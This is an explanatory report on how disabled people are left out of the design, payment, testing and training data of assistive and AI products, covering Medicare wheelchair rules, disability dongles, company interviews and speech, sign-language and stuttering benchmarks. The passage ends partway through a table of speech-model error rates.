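# Disabled people and the technology sold to them: exclusion from design, limits on inspection and repair, and gaps in accountability

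## What the technology is, who uses it and who chooses it

Assistive technology is any device or software that a disabled person uses to do something that would otherwise be harder or impossible. Examples include white canes, wheelchairs and phone apps that describe photographs to blind people. Disabled people are the intended users of these products but seldom design them, and in many cases someone else chooses and pays for them. Many newer products run on AI models, so they also involve the company that trained the model, which the user never meets.

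About 1.3 billion people, or 16% of the world's population, live with a significant disability, the World Health Organization estimated in its fact sheet *Disability* (2023). The number is growing as people live longer and chronic diseases become more common. This very diverse group includes people with dementia, blindness or a spinal cord injury, and age, sex and income change what those conditions mean in daily life. Some people have several impairments. Others, especially older and Deaf people, may not think of themselves as disabled, as the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, noted in *Disability technology* (2025).

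The world's 1.3 billion disabled people are not one large market, because they need different products. A braille display, for example, does not help a sighted person who cannot grip a cup. The Royal Society lists this variety, along with disabled people's low average incomes, among the reasons private companies may find assistive products unprofitable. Supply falls well short of need. According to WHO's *Assistive technology* (2024), more than 2.5 billion people need at least one assistive product. This is more than the number of disabled people, partly because WHO counts glasses. In some low-income countries, as few as 3% of the people who need such products have them, compared with 90% in some rich countries.

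### What the products do

A visual description tool is an app or wearable that uses AI to describe images or surroundings to blind and low-vision people. The user points a phone camera at a letter or a shelf of tins, and the phone reads out a description. Blind people had a large part in developing and testing two widely used examples, Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Why AI fairness conversations must include disabled people*.

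Captioning software turns speech into text on a screen quickly enough for a deaf person to follow a meeting without booking a human captioner. The same kind of speech recognition lets people who cannot type dictate text or control a computer by voice. With a communication aid, a person who cannot speak selects words or pictures by touch, switch or eye movement, and the device speaks them. Some aids now use language models to predict the rest of a phrase, which saves a lot of effort for someone who picks out one letter at a time.

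Other products act on the body or carry it. A powered wheelchair contains a small computer that converts joystick movements into motor speeds, and for a user with tremor or spasms the acceleration and turning settings can matter as much as the frame. An exoskeleton is a strap-on motorised frame that lets some people with paralysed legs stand and walk short distances, usually with crutches. A cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve through electrodes in the inner ear and gives many deaf people access to speech, but a wearer who dislikes the internal part cannot simply swap it for another brand.

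The Royal Society commissioned a survey of a panel of 850 disabled people in the UK, of whom 62% used digital assistive technology. Of those users, 53% said that without it they could not live as they did, or that daily life would be significantly more difficult. The survey defined this technology broadly, including the writing aid Grammarly as well as screen readers (software that reads the contents of a screen aloud), so the figure covers very different degrees of reliance.

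In 2015, just before Naomi Saphra started a PhD in Scotland, nerve damage in her hands made typing too painful. She had been programming for a decade. She taught herself to code by voice and now writes her programs and research papers with Talon, a voice-control system she has customised heavily. "I rely on it completely," she told the Harvard Gazette, adding that without AI speech-to-text she would have no career. She wants makers to release assistive tools as open source, with an accessible interface, so that non-programmers can adapt them too.

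### Two models of disability

Whether a product counts as good depends on how one understands disability. In the medical model, disability is a defect of the body that needs correcting, while in the social model it results from barriers in the world around a person.

The medical and social models of disability differ over who should judge whether a wheelchair user needs a seat elevator, a motor that raises the seat of a powered wheelchair by up to about 30 centimetres. On the medical model, the user's legs cannot bring her to standing height and the motor makes up part of the loss, so a clinician can judge whether her impairment is severe enough to justify the cost. On the social model, she has trouble reaching kitchen shelves and bank counters because builders set their heights for people who stand. Either a seat elevator or lower shelves could help, and the user is best placed to say which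 she needs.

The social model underlies the United Nations convention on disability rights and much disability campaigning, but it fits some people's lives badly. A ramp does not relieve chronic pain, and the Royal Society notes that some people with chronic pain do not fully recognise themselves in the model. WHO takes a middle position, in which disability comes from the interaction between a person's health condition and their surroundings.

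The medical model is still influential in AI research. In *Cripping AI*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point to systems that correct stuttered speech or train autistic people to behave more like non-autistic people. They consider such work ableist, meaning that it treats non-disabled bodies and minds as the norm and others as lesser. Ableism also helps to explain the "disability dongle", Liz Jackson's term for a device "for" disabled people that wins praise despite their objections to it. Tang and colleagues also observe that AI developers often limit disabled people to supplying training data or late feedback, with little say over a system's goals. Their paper is a critique based partly on case studies from their own research, so it does not measure how common the pattern is.

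### Who pays and who chooses

The payer buys the product for the user and may be an insurer, public programme, employer, school or website owner. In the United States, for example, many people can be involved in getting a powered wheelchair from its maker to its user. Many private insurers copy the rules of Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people.

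The maker decides which models exist and has good reason to build what insurers will cover. *Practitioner & DMEPOS Supplier Information on Power Mobility Devices* (2022), a booklet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the steps that follow. A doctor or other qualified practitioner examines the patient within the six months before ordering a chair and records why a cane, walker, manual wheelchair or scooter would not be enough at home. Often a physical or occupational therapist evaluates the patient separately. Most powered chairs also require input from an assistive technology professional. *Clinicians* (2025), from CGS, one of the private contractors that handle Medicare claims, makes clear that the supplier employs this person. The professional may well know more about wheelchairs than anyone else involved, but works for the company that will sell the chair. A contractor then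 approves or rejects the request before delivery, and either the practitioner or the supplier checks that the chair fits through the patient's doorways.

The only criterion for a powered wheelchair that concerns the patient's own wishes is that the patient must not have expressed unwillingness to use it at home.

Because these rules consider only a person's needs at home, someone who can walk from bed to bathroom but not to the shops will usually fail to qualify. CMS has reasons for restricting coverage. Allegations of wheelchair fraud prompted it to rewrite its guidance in 2005, and it still reports a high rate of improper payments for powered devices.

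*Expensive, frustrating, demoralizing* (Mudrick, Breslin and Odierna, 2025) reports an online survey that asked wheelchair users how the process had gone. The Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund ran it in spring 2023 and received 307 valid responses through advocacy groups and social media. People with a grievance were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not represent all wheelchair users. About 43% of respondents had received a denial in the previous five years, and about 60% of the denials concerned a component, such as a seat elevator or a particular cushion, rather than the whole chair. Suppliers often steered requests towards what they thought insurance would cover, and one respondent wrote that the "customer" was the insurance company.

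The seat elevator also shows that users can change what a payer covers, though slowly. Peter Thomas, a lawyer who has walked on artificial legs since childhood, speaks for a coalition of 103 non-profit groups. He recounted the history at a March 2026 hearing, transcribed in Noridian's *Power Mobility Devices and Wheelchair Options/Accessories Open Meeting* (2026). For years Medicare regarded the elevator as a convenience or a luxury. The coalition filed a formal request for coverage in September 2020. In May 2023 CMS agreed to cover elevators on complex chairs and, in its *National Coverage Determination (NCD)*, left those on basic chairs to its contractors' discretion.

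In February 2026 the contractors proposed not to cover elevators on basic chairs, saying the evidence of benefit was of very low certainty. Thomas replied that a lack of studies on a diagnosis does not show that patients with it have no need. He has a point, since small and varied groups of patients rarely get large trials, though a payer with no evidence standard would have trouble refusing anything. *New LCDs Released for Power Mobility & Wheelchair Options* (Wolfson, 2026) reports that in November the contractors published a final policy that does cover the elevator on basic chairs. The policy takes effect on 20 December, a little over six years after the coalition's request. To qualify, patients must, among other things, rely on the chair as their main way of moving around the home and need substantial help with transfers or daily tasks.

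A billing rule can keep people from getting a product even without a refusal. From 2016, Medicare patients who wanted an ultralight manual wheelchair in carbon fibre or titanium had to pay the full price upfront, often several thousand dollars, and claim money back later. Many did not buy one, according to Roll Call's *Bill easing seniors’ wheelchair upgrade costs clears Senate* (2026). On 10 November 2026 President Trump signed a bill that changes the payment rules (EconoTimes, *Trump Signs Four Bills on Bankruptcy, Medicare and the National Taxpayer Advocate*, 2026). Buyers will pay upfront only the difference between a standard chair and the lighter one. Representative Frank Pallone backed the bill but worried that it would help only those who could afford that difference.

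Website accessibility tools put more distance between user and buyer. The common kind, called an overlay, is code that a website owner adds to its pages. It adds a menu for changing things like text size and contrast, and tries to repair faults automatically, for example by generating missing image descriptions for screen readers. The vendor decides what the tool repairs and how. The site's owner, perhaps a shop or a university, chooses the vendor and pays a subscription, which costs far less than rebuilding the site and may look like protection against a lawsuit. A blind visitor who already uses her own screen reader has no part in the purchase, and her only alternative to using the site with the overlay may be to leave. She is also the person best able to tell whether the tool works, which the owner often cannot judge from the vendor's claims. The US Federal Trade Commission brought a case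 against one vendor, accessiBe, over such claims.

Around two thirds of people with assistive products reported paying for them out of pocket, according to MEDBOX's *Global Report on assistive technology*, a summary of a 2022 study by WHO and the UN children's agency UNICEF. In the survey by Mudrick and colleagues, a quarter of American wheelchair users had bought their latest device without medical insurance, mostly with their own money. They had more choice and shorter delays, but about 69% were satisfied with the device, no better than the 66% to 83% among people with various kinds of insurance. Some had bought online without seeing the chair first, and some had gone into debt.

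### The powers to inspect, to change and to make someone answer

Choosing a product does not guarantee control over it afterwards. A person can own a device outright and still lack all three of the powers that matter here.

The power to inspect is the ability to find out what a product does and how well. For a visual description tool, that could mean knowing how often it misreads medicine labels, or being able to check its description of a particular label. For a wheelchair, it could mean reading the fault codes that its computer stores.

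The power to change is the ability to alter a product's settings, parts or code, or to have someone of one's choice do it. It includes repair, which several US states have passed laws to protect for wheelchairs. Saphra has a good deal of this power because Talon permits customisation and she can program. A wheelchair user whose chair turns too sharply may have to wait for the supplier's technician to adjust one setting.

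Users have the power to make someone answer when an identifiable party has a duty to respond to a failure and they can invoke that duty by complaint, appeal or lawsuit. This power depends partly on the power to inspect, since a complaint about a fault is hard to win without evidence of it. It also often goes unused. Among respondents to the American wheelchair survey who had received a denial, 63% did not appeal, although slightly more than half of those who did appeal won. Fewer than half of those who answered a question on the subject said that a supplier or clinician had told them of their right to appeal. Such an appeal is against the insurer, so it may win a patient her seat elevator but gives her no claim against the company that built the chair.

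## How product teams leave disabled people out

A company that builds a wheelchair or a captioning app makes most of its choices long before users can complain about them. A product team picks a problem, finds money and staff, recruits people to try early versions, takes the product through internal review and launches it. Disabled people can be left out at each of these stages, often unintentionally.

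### Choosing the problem

Liz Jackson, who writes about design and disability, coined the term "disability dongle" as a joke in 2019. She originally defined it as a well-meant, "elegant, yet useless solution to a problem we never knew we had" (quoted in *Toward Inclusion and Accessibility in Visualization Research*, 2022). A dongle is an adaptor that lets a device plug into a system it does not fit, and Jackson thought these products similarly adapted people to systems they did not fit.

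She explained the idea at length with Alex Haagaard and Rua Williams in *Disability Dongle*, a 2022 essay on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology. By then she defined a disability dongle by the praise it won despite disabled people's objections, so a device could work fairly well and still count as one.

One of the essay's main examples is Lechal, a vibrating shoe for guiding blind walkers. Anirudh Sharma, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard Labs, began work on it at a design workshop in Pune, India, in 2011. The company's website treated the white cane as a problem because it had changed little in a century. Jackson and her co-authors reply that blind people kept the cane because it is reliable and fairly cheap. The shoe did go on sale, but after excluding reviews by unverified buyers, Jackson and her co-authors found that its Amazon rating averaged 2.5 out of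 5. Most of the remaining reviewers reported serious problems, particularly with navigation. By 2022 the shoe's pages on Amazon and Best Buy were defunct. A handful of reviews is weak evidence, though it is consistent with the shoe's disappearance from both sites.

The other example is research at Stanford University, publicised by The New York Times in 2019, on whether Google Glass, spectacles with a small built-in computer, could help teach autistic children to make eye contact and recognise emotions. Jackson and her co-authors think the researchers were wrong to locate the problem in the children rather than in the people who punish them for communicating differently. Their objection is to the goal, so evidence that the spectacles worked would not answer it. Some autistic people may still want help reading faces, and a team could find out by asking them before choosing the project.

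Research on technology for disabled people often aims to treat the user. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) includes a review of work on robots for autistic people. Most of the papers reviewed had this aim, and researchers applied the medical model more often than any other. Tang and colleagues describe a project whose researchers instead questioned why charts and graphs rely on sight at all, and worked on helping blind and low-vision people produce their own audio and tactile versions.

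Jackson's joke was a response to a cycle in which disabled people test prototypes that never reach the market. As the essay describes it, students or designers take up an idea, often one that has already had press coverage, and either ask disabled people to try it or imagine how they would. Reporters repeat the announcement and rarely interview anyone the product is supposed to help. The designers may win a prize, but the testers have no say in what happens next and usually get no product. An abandoned project leaves little behind except broken web links, so another team can invent the same thing again.

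A few months after the Lechal vibrating shoe launched, ABC News reported that students at the University of Texas had invented a vibrating shoe for blind people. One of them demonstrated it in a blindfold and told the reporter, "if someone were to wear these shoes besides me, that would be great." This kind of test is flawed because, as Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, put it, "putting a blindfold on does not give you intuition" about what works for a blind person. He said this in a speech that opens *Inclusive design, sustainability and ethical concerns*, a chapter of the Royal Society's 2025 report.

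In 2021 an Austrian company was trying to bring a similar product, Innomake, to market for €3,200. Markus Raffer, a partner in the firm, has a visual impairment, and the firm stresses in its publicity that disabled people took part at every stage. Jackson and her co-authors are still sceptical, because the designer decides whom to recruit, what to ask and which answers matter. Their argument is good against a firm that consults blind people only after it has settled on a shoe, but weaker where a visually impaired person helps to run the firm. The essay has no evidence on whether Innomake's customers like it. It also relies on individual cases, so the share of prototypes that end up like Lechal remains unknown.

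Some disabled people would gain more from hearing about existing products than from a new one. In the Royal Society's survey of disabled people, run by the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers, 58% of those who did not use digital assistive technology said they would use it if they knew what was on the market. This was the most common answer to a question about what would help, ahead of training at 36%. Among non-users, 55% said they had no need of such technology, and 19% did not know enough about it or lacked confidence. A team that starts with an invention and then looks for users will tend to miss why people don't use existing products and what would help them.

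In a UK poll of 1,032 disabled adults, 40% said that involving disabled people in design and testing would make AI more accessible, according to *Disabled people urge role in AI design to improve access* (Tarre, 2026). This was the most common answer, followed by easier interfaces (38%), better information about what AI can do for disabled people (37%) and help with getting started (36%). A sample of this size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the order of the four means little. One in five respondents did not think AI products could help disabled people, and another 18% did not know. In a separate survey of 2,000 UK adults, 34% chose involvement in design. Business Disability Forum, which advises employers and campaigns for involvement in design, paid the polling company Opinium to survey the disabled adults, so the exact wording of the question matters.

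### Money and staff

Outsiders seldom see how a large company makes these choices. Moharana, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Accessibility People, You Go Work on That Thing of Yours over There*, interviewed 25 people who work on generative AI at one multinational technology company. The paper does not name the company, but all six authors worked there and five list Google as their affiliation. They chose the 25 from 81 volunteers to cover a range of jobs: six data scientists, five product managers, four safety analysts, four people in user experience (the study and design of how people use a product) and several engineers and researchers. Seven of the 25 identified as disabled. In hour-long interviews, each person described one to three projects and said where disability had come up or could have.

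All but one of the 25 people interviewed worked in the United States, and another company may do things differently. The authors usually heard from only one member of a team, so they could not check one account against another. They had also advertised partly through accessibility groups, and one safety analyst said she had signed up to make clear that the company needed to do better. The interviews are therefore good evidence of how exclusion happens, but not of how often it does. The authors' jobs could have biased them for or against the company, since it employed them but most were also experienced accessibility researchers.

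A research manager with more than ten years at the company said that his AI accessibility projects always came back to one question: "Who's paying for the UX study, the resources, the data". He thought teams should include these costs in the original budget. Otherwise, every later fix needs money that another team has already planned to spend elsewhere.

Arguments over who is responsible get worse when several teams share a product. One manager's software team and a hardware team each said the other was responsible for an accessibility fault. A data scientist described a content-creation tool that ran on another team's foundation model, a general AI model that can be built into many products. The company supplied the tool to outside customers. If the model produced skewed images, the data scientist did not know whether the model team, the tool team or the customers would have to act, whatever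 the company's overall legal responsibility might be.

Staff cuts had removed some of the people who could have settled such questions. The same software manager found an accessibility expert to help her team, then lost that contact in a reorganisation and layoffs. A product manager remembered a central accessibility team that held office hours, but templates and self-service tools had since replaced it. The research manager guessed that 80% of the user-experience staff on his current project had no accessibility experience.

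Some employees filled the gaps themselves. The software manager discovered that her product's requirements document did not mention accessibility, so she added it and spent six months finding testers and engineers and reminding colleagues. The program manager eventually found some money for the work. The software manager thought this was because people were tired of hearing her go on about it. Volunteers also tested models from the point of view of various groups, including disabled people, and an association of disabled employees gathered feedback and lobbied executives. More widely, the Royal Society found that where companies invest in accessibility, disabled employees have often driven it. These efforts depend on those employees having the energy to continue and keeping their jobs.

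Including disabled people in product design also requires companies to employ them. Someone who relies on a screen reader will have a hard time joining a team whose drawing software doesn't work with it. The Royal Society recommends investing in design software that disabled people can use, along with training and accessible university courses, so that more of them can become designers.

### Finding people to test with

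A user-experience researcher told Moharana and colleagues that study teams must justify including "niche" participants, among them disabled people. The researcher thought it right not to oversample or overburden small populations. But as a result, most researchers did not recruit disabled people unless the study was about disability.

User studies that don't focus on disabled people usually include a few disabled participants. One manager thought their company aimed for about 10% of participants to identify as disabled, a category that includes both deafness and chronic pain. That would be two people in a study of 20, whereas matching disabled people's share of the world's population would take three.

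How much can two people reveal? Suppose that a barrier in a product, such as a button that a screen reader cannot find, affects a share *p* of disabled users. A randomly chosen disabled participant will not be affected with probability 1 − *p*. If the participants are independent of one another, the chance that none of *n* people is affected is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that the study includes at least one affected person is therefore

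1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a barrier affects one disabled user in ten, a study with two disabled participants has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of including anyone affected, so it will miss the barrier about four times out of five. Raising that chance to 95% takes 29 disabled participants, which at a 10% quota means a study of 290 people. The table gives the chance for rarer and more common barriers.

| Disabled participants | Whole study at a 10% quota | Barrier affects 5% | Barrier affects 10% | Barrier affects 30% |
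|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| 10 | 100 | 40% | 65% | 97% |
| 29 | 290 | 77% | 95% | over 99% |

These figures are slightly optimistic because they assume that an affected person will run into the barrier during the session, that the researcher will notice, and that the sample is random. People who volunteer for technology studies are probably better than average at working around faults. However, a team that ran 15 small studies with two new disabled people in each would reach 30 in total, and an experienced tester can also spot faults that would not affect her personally. Even so, one study with two disabled participants is not an adequate test of whether a product works for disabled people. A simple improvement would be to set a number of disabled participants instead of a percentage, since the number needed does not depend on how many other people are in the study.

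Even a generous quota can bring in the wrong people. The company had cut its standard recruitment questions about disability to three. When an image generator kept producing faulty pictures of people with limb differences, a safety analyst's team needed help from people with prosthetic limbs, but the questions were not detailed enough to identify them. The team considered recruiting from the company's own staff but could not put a group together.

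In another case, the researcher who spoke of "niche" participants wanted to study how employees who use assistive technology fared with the company's internal IT support. Approval took so long that the team had moved on to other priorities by the time it came, and the study never took place.

Disabled people who take part in research sometimes face barriers in the research itself. Some told the Research Institute for Disabled Consumers about a survey with checkboxes they could not use and a non-disclosure agreement in an inaccessible digital format. The Royal Society argues that companies should pay participants and, because many take part out of altruism, tell them what changed as a result.

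Academic teams do not do much better, even when they build devices specifically for disabled people. Only about half of user studies of physically assistive robots, such as robotic arms that help with eating, include people from the group the robot is for, according to *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024). The rate is lower for studies that evaluate a finished system. In one study described in *Evaluating Assistive Technologies on a Trade Fair* (2024), researchers interviewed three people from the target group about controlling a robot, then ran the rest of the evaluation with non-disabled people. In another, only one of the six people who tested a control system was a potential user. Tests with non-disabled people can show that a robot moves safely and responds correctly to its controls, but they are a poor guide to whether someone with a tremor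 or little grip can work those controls for an hour.

Teams can exclude disabled people from data as well as from studies. One data scientist told Moharana and colleagues that some of the speech recordings in an analysis were unintelligible. A coworker said they probably came from users with speech disabilities, but nobody could confirm this or had a plan for such recordings, so the team left them out. The analysis then described only speakers whom the system could already understand, and anyone relying on it would have overestimated how well the product worked. Teams ordinarily leave out bad recordings, and in most datasets this does little harm because background noise or a broken microphone can affect anybody. In this case, though, the recordings may have been unintelligible because of the speakers' disabilities.

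### Internal review

Large companies have review processes to catch what a team has missed. The company in the study had two that could cover disability. Its long-standing accessibility guidelines list specific faults in websites and apps, such as missing captions, and explain how to fix them. Product teams generally check their own work against these guidelines. Newer "responsible AI" guidelines deal with harms such as bias and unsafe content. They are more general and were changing while the interviews took place. A central team usually carries out the responsible AI review.

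An AI model that portrays disabled people in an insulting way could fall under either heading. Employees had seen several cases. One image model gave a disabled person an extra hand, and another produced an angry old man in a wheelchair when asked for a disabled person. Employees were often unsure which review covered such problems, and the company generally had no process for deciding.

The responsible-AI reviews tended to leave disability out. One safety analyst listed gender, race and religion among the things the team tested for and added, "we focus on all but we never focused on disability." A researcher who helped plan safety tests regularly proposed looking at disability, but partner teams usually ignored or rejected the suggestion, sometimes citing a lack of resources. Another analyst reviewed a system for detecting people in images. The team had compared its accuracy across gender,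 skin tone and age, and seemed confused when the analyst asked about people with disabilities or bodily differences.

*AccessEval* (2025), which introduces a test for disability bias, reports that existing fairness benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, concentrate on gender, race and political ideology. A reviewer who picks an established test will therefore usually get one that omits disability.

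Reviewers also had no rule for how serious an accessibility problem had to be to delay a launch. A safety analyst had not asked for some products to be tested with a screen reader, which she called a gap. Her standard for raising an issue was "does this look extra bad to me? Okay, let me flag it." In another case, a research engineer found that an early model showed too many wheelchair users and people with cerebral palsy, and traced this to particular training data. Changing the data was complicated, and he never tried.

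In one case, following a company's safety policy would have shut out blind users. A team wanted to launch a feature that would let blind and low-vision people ask questions about an image. The policy required a safety classifier, a program that detects and blocks inappropriate material such as pornography. If the classifier flagged an image, sighted users could still look at it, but blind users would get no description. The safety analyst who told Moharana and colleagues about this thought the company should go against its policy in this case.

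The company's position has some merit, because its model would be writing new sexual text, which the policy is meant to prevent, and a classifier cannot easily tell a blind adult from a child. But the person asking already has the picture, and a filter that works by subject will also block images such as medical photographs and classical nudes. A plain factual description, subject to the same age checks as the image, would address most of the concern. The analyst noticed the conflict by comparing what the two groups of users would receive, which neither set of guidelines seems to have required.

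### Launch

As launch nears, leaving something out is often the quickest way to stay on schedule. A software manager described a voice product that had no captions, although the company's own rules required them. The discovery caused a panic, and she blamed the omission on nobody on the team having the job of remembering accessibility. Senior leaders could exempt teams from the guidelines, usually temporarily. An engineering manager admitted that their own team had shipped a product that was "not the most accessible tool".

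The Royal Society traces much of this to the idea of a minimum viable product, the simplest version a company can release to learn whether people want it. Teams typically don't count accessibility among the things that version needs. Disabled people then comment on a finished product, when acting on their suggestions means rebuilding part of it. If a team designs a headset around hand gestures and then hears from someone who cannot make them, it can add a workaround, but it is unlikely to start again.

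Companies can keep improving a product after launch, which is fairly easy with software. At a Royal Society meeting with Sony PlayStation, participants described game developers who collect comments from disabled players on the chat service Discord and change the game in the next update. This only works for people who can use the product well enough to have an opinion about it. A data scientist in the study by Moharana and colleagues pointed out that a product requiring spoken conversation will shut out many people with speech disabilities, who will also be unable to report the problem through it. A manager who looks at the feedback will see no complaints from them. In *What HR leaders get wrong about AI and disabled employees*, Ruck, who leads the technology group at Business Disability Forum, similarly warns employers against assuming that a workplace tool is fine because nobody has raised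 an issue.

### The companies' reasons

Companies have four main reasons for leaving disabled people out: cost, the small size of each disability group, privacy rules and the burden on participants. Each has some merit, but they vary a good deal in strength.

Cost is a serious concern for small firms. *XR for All* (2024) reports interviews with developers of extended reality, which covers virtual reality headsets and similar products. Developers at startups put survival first. One thought it unfair to ask someone to give up three years of their life, for nothing, to provide access for "these other people". The phrase is ugly, but a company with a year's money left may have to choose between accessibility and finishing its product. Mid-sized companies had fewer resources than the largest ones but felt less of this pressure than startups did.

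Surveying disabled people can be cheap. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) describes a survey with separate versions for seven disability groups, including blind people, autistic people and people with reduced mobility. Each version drew 15 to 18 responses. Participants received $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus up to $4 if they needed extra time, which was more common among people using assistive technology. Even if everyone had received the full bonus, the payments would have totaled less than $1,100. A prototype test costs far more than an online survey because it needs staff, equipment and perhaps travel. For a multinational company, either cost is tiny, and the main expense is the engineering time needed to fix the problems that tests reveal.

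Ruck argues that fixing accessibility late may cost up to 100 times more than building it in, but attributes this only to "some research". It is plausible that late fixes cost more, since changing a design is cheaper than changing a finished product, but the figure of 100 is too poorly sourced to use in a budget.

The second reason is that each group of disabled users is too small to matter commercially. In *XR for All*, 21 developers said they would add accessibility features mainly if they knew that many disabled people would use them, and some wanted hard data for each feature. This is a normal thing for a business to ask, but few blind people will buy a headset they cannot use, so the sales figures will always seem to confirm that there was no demand. For a mass-market product, the groups also add up, and their needs overlap with those of a much larger number of people who would never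 call themselves disabled. In a YouGov survey of about 2,000 British adults for the Royal Society, 47% of those aged 18 to 24 said they used support tools such as speech recognition, adaptive keyboards or magnification. Some of them presumably use these tools only because they dislike typing, but they still add to the demand.

The research manager in the study by Moharana and colleagues won over executives by promising a "curb cut" effect, in which features made for disabled people also help others, as dropped kerbs help people with prams as well as wheelchair users. This argument is effective for features with wide appeal, such as captions, but it doesn't help the case for features that only deafblind people will want, such as good support for braille displays. The objection that the market is too small is strongest for specialised devices with no wider use. Public money is probably the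 better answer there, and the Royal Society suggests subsidies for buyers and support for new developers.

Privacy rules protect people from real harm, such as a manager learning of a health condition an employee wanted to keep private, or a company leaking a list of its disabled customers. But the rules that ended the IT support study protected nobody in the end, because the employees it was meant for kept whatever problems they had. University researchers also face ethics reviews, and they do manage to recruit. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of disabled people's use of AI assistants, the researchers got approval from Carnegie Mellon University and advertised through disability organisations, online groups and a national blindness organisation that handles recruitment requests. People applied through a short form, and the researchers gave priority to groups with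 few applicants, such as deaf people and people with several disabilities. Twelve people took part and were paid $20 each.

A company could copy most of this and approve a standard procedure once, so that each team did not have to wait. But the twelve were experienced with technology, and several worked in software or assistive technology, so a company that recruited only in this way would hear little from people who struggle to use a phone.

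The reason with the best evidence is the burden on participants. *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (2025) reports tests of AI communication aids with people who have aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. Although the researchers had planned around the participants' condition, many participants found it hard to understand the words on the screen or remember the tutorial. Most were older adults with little experience of computers, and testing over Zoom tired them. The researchers stopped asking them to operate the systems and instead used the systems to prompt discussion. This was easier on everyone, but the researchers suspected that some of the feedback became too favourable because participants were judging a tool they had not had to use themselves.

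Taking part in studies is a real burden for disabled people, and reducing it can make the results somewhat less accurate, but that does not justify a company leaving people out for their own good. Shorter sessions, better pay and more participants would all ease the burden, whereas recruiting only two disabled people per study leaves those two to answer every question about disability. The people asked to take part should also decide for themselves whether a study is worth the effort. People with intellectual disabilities often don't get that choice. The Royal Society warns that researchers may exclude them entirely because they are perceived as unable to give informed consent.

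## How training data and tests leave disabled people out

An AI model learns from examples, and its developers then test it on further examples. Disabled people can be left out when someone collects the examples, when someone writes down the correct answers, when a team trains the model, and when a benchmark reduces the results to one score. The data scientist's team threw away unintelligible speech recordings at the collecting stage. These losses tend to carry over into the test, because the test often comes from the same collection as the training data.

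### Collecting the examples

Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model from OpenAI, was trained on 680,000 hours of audio. Between 2008 and 2023, the largest public English collection suitable for training and testing models on dysarthric speech held 22 hours from 16 people, according to *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025). Dysarthria is slurred, weak or slow speech caused by damage to the control of the speech muscles, for example in cerebral palsy or Parkinson's disease. Over those years, the lowest error rates fell by a factor of three for dysarthric speech and five for other speech.

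The Speech Accessibility Project, which recruits speakers through the University of Illinois and patient organisations, has since released about 415 hours of speech from 524 people, each with one of five conditions. This is a big improvement, but people with Parkinson's disease supplied about 73% of the training audio because the project recruited only them for most of the recording period. The collection includes far fewer people with Down syndrome, cerebral palsy or a past stroke.

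Most collections of stuttered speech come from controlled sessions where people do tasks such as reading aloud in front of researchers. Tang and colleagues object that stuttering changes with the listener and the setting, and that people may feel less able to stutter openly in front of someone who does not stutter.

In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2026) point out that standard image collections consist overwhelmingly of good pictures, and that researchers who work with blind people's photos have often filed the blurred ones under "other" or dropped them from the analysis. Blurred photos are normal when the photographer is blind, so a collection that leaves them out will misrepresent the people it is supposed to help.

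### Deciding what counts as correct

Developers also need a ground truth, the answers they count as correct when they train or test a model. Tang and colleagues argue that hearing, sighted or fluent people usually supply these answers, even for products meant for disabled people. A high score then shows how closely the model agrees with non-disabled people. More data labelled the same way would not fix this, since the model would only learn the same judgements more thoroughly.

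Some long-standing sign language benchmarks consist of signing by interpreters, who are often hearing people who learned sign language as a second language. In a survey of more than 10,000 deaf signers in China, fewer than 10% could fully understand the interpreting on television, because hearing interpreters usually keep Chinese grammar when they sign. A translation system that copied such interpreters perfectly would get a perfect score on a benchmark of their signing but be of limited use to most of those viewers. Interpreters outside television may do better, but an accuracy figure for a sign language system still means little unless its developers say whose signing they scored it against.

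Labels can also lose information because developers often reduce each sign to a simple written token, leaving out the meaning carried by facial expression, body movement and the use of space. For the same reason, deaf people have strongly objected to gloves that claim to translate American Sign Language by tracking the hands. There may also be no single correct version of a sign language to aim for. Indonesia alone would have more than 500 sign languages if every regional and urban variety of signing had its own name.

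Sighted crowdworkers typically write the reference descriptions for blind people's tools, usually without knowing what the blind person wants to find out. A car expert and a graphic designer would describe the same car differently, and a blind person might need either description. Tang and colleagues accept that a single answer can work for simple questions, such as the brand of a product in a clear photo.

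The paper's remaining example is stuttering. In one widely cited English dataset, annotators who stutter disagreed with the existing labels on more than 25% of the clips. They used cues such as breathing and speed that other annotators tended to miss. Stuttering can be hard to hear when a person swaps words to avoid getting stuck, and a deliberate pause can sound like a stutter. The paper's objection to software that corrects stuttering also covers captioning systems that delete repeated sounds by default, since many people who stutter would like the option of captions that keep those sounds.

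The weak point of Tang and colleagues' argument is practical. Buyers and regulators need some fixed standard to compare two products, and the paper's suggestions, such as recording several annotators' views and testing systems in people's daily tasks, would make comparison harder. One author has lived experience of stuttering but none is deaf or blind, so they too are interpreting other people's experience when they write about sign language and blindness.

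Researchers can use stuttered speech to measure how much the choice of ground truth matters. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. Suppose someone says "I I want to um go", meaning "I want to go", and a system writes down every word. Its error rate is 0% against the verbatim transcript but 50% against the intended sentence, because it has added two words to a four-word sentence.

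In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) ran 11 freely available models on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stutter and scored every transcript both ways. The table shows four of the better models, with each one's rank among the 11 in brackets.

| Model | Error against intended words | Error against verbatim transcript |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% (1st) | 22.0% (2nd) |
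| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% (2nd) | 25.0% (3rd) |
| NVIDIA FastConformer | 25.6% (4th) | 25.5% (4th) |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% (5th) | 17.2% (1st) |

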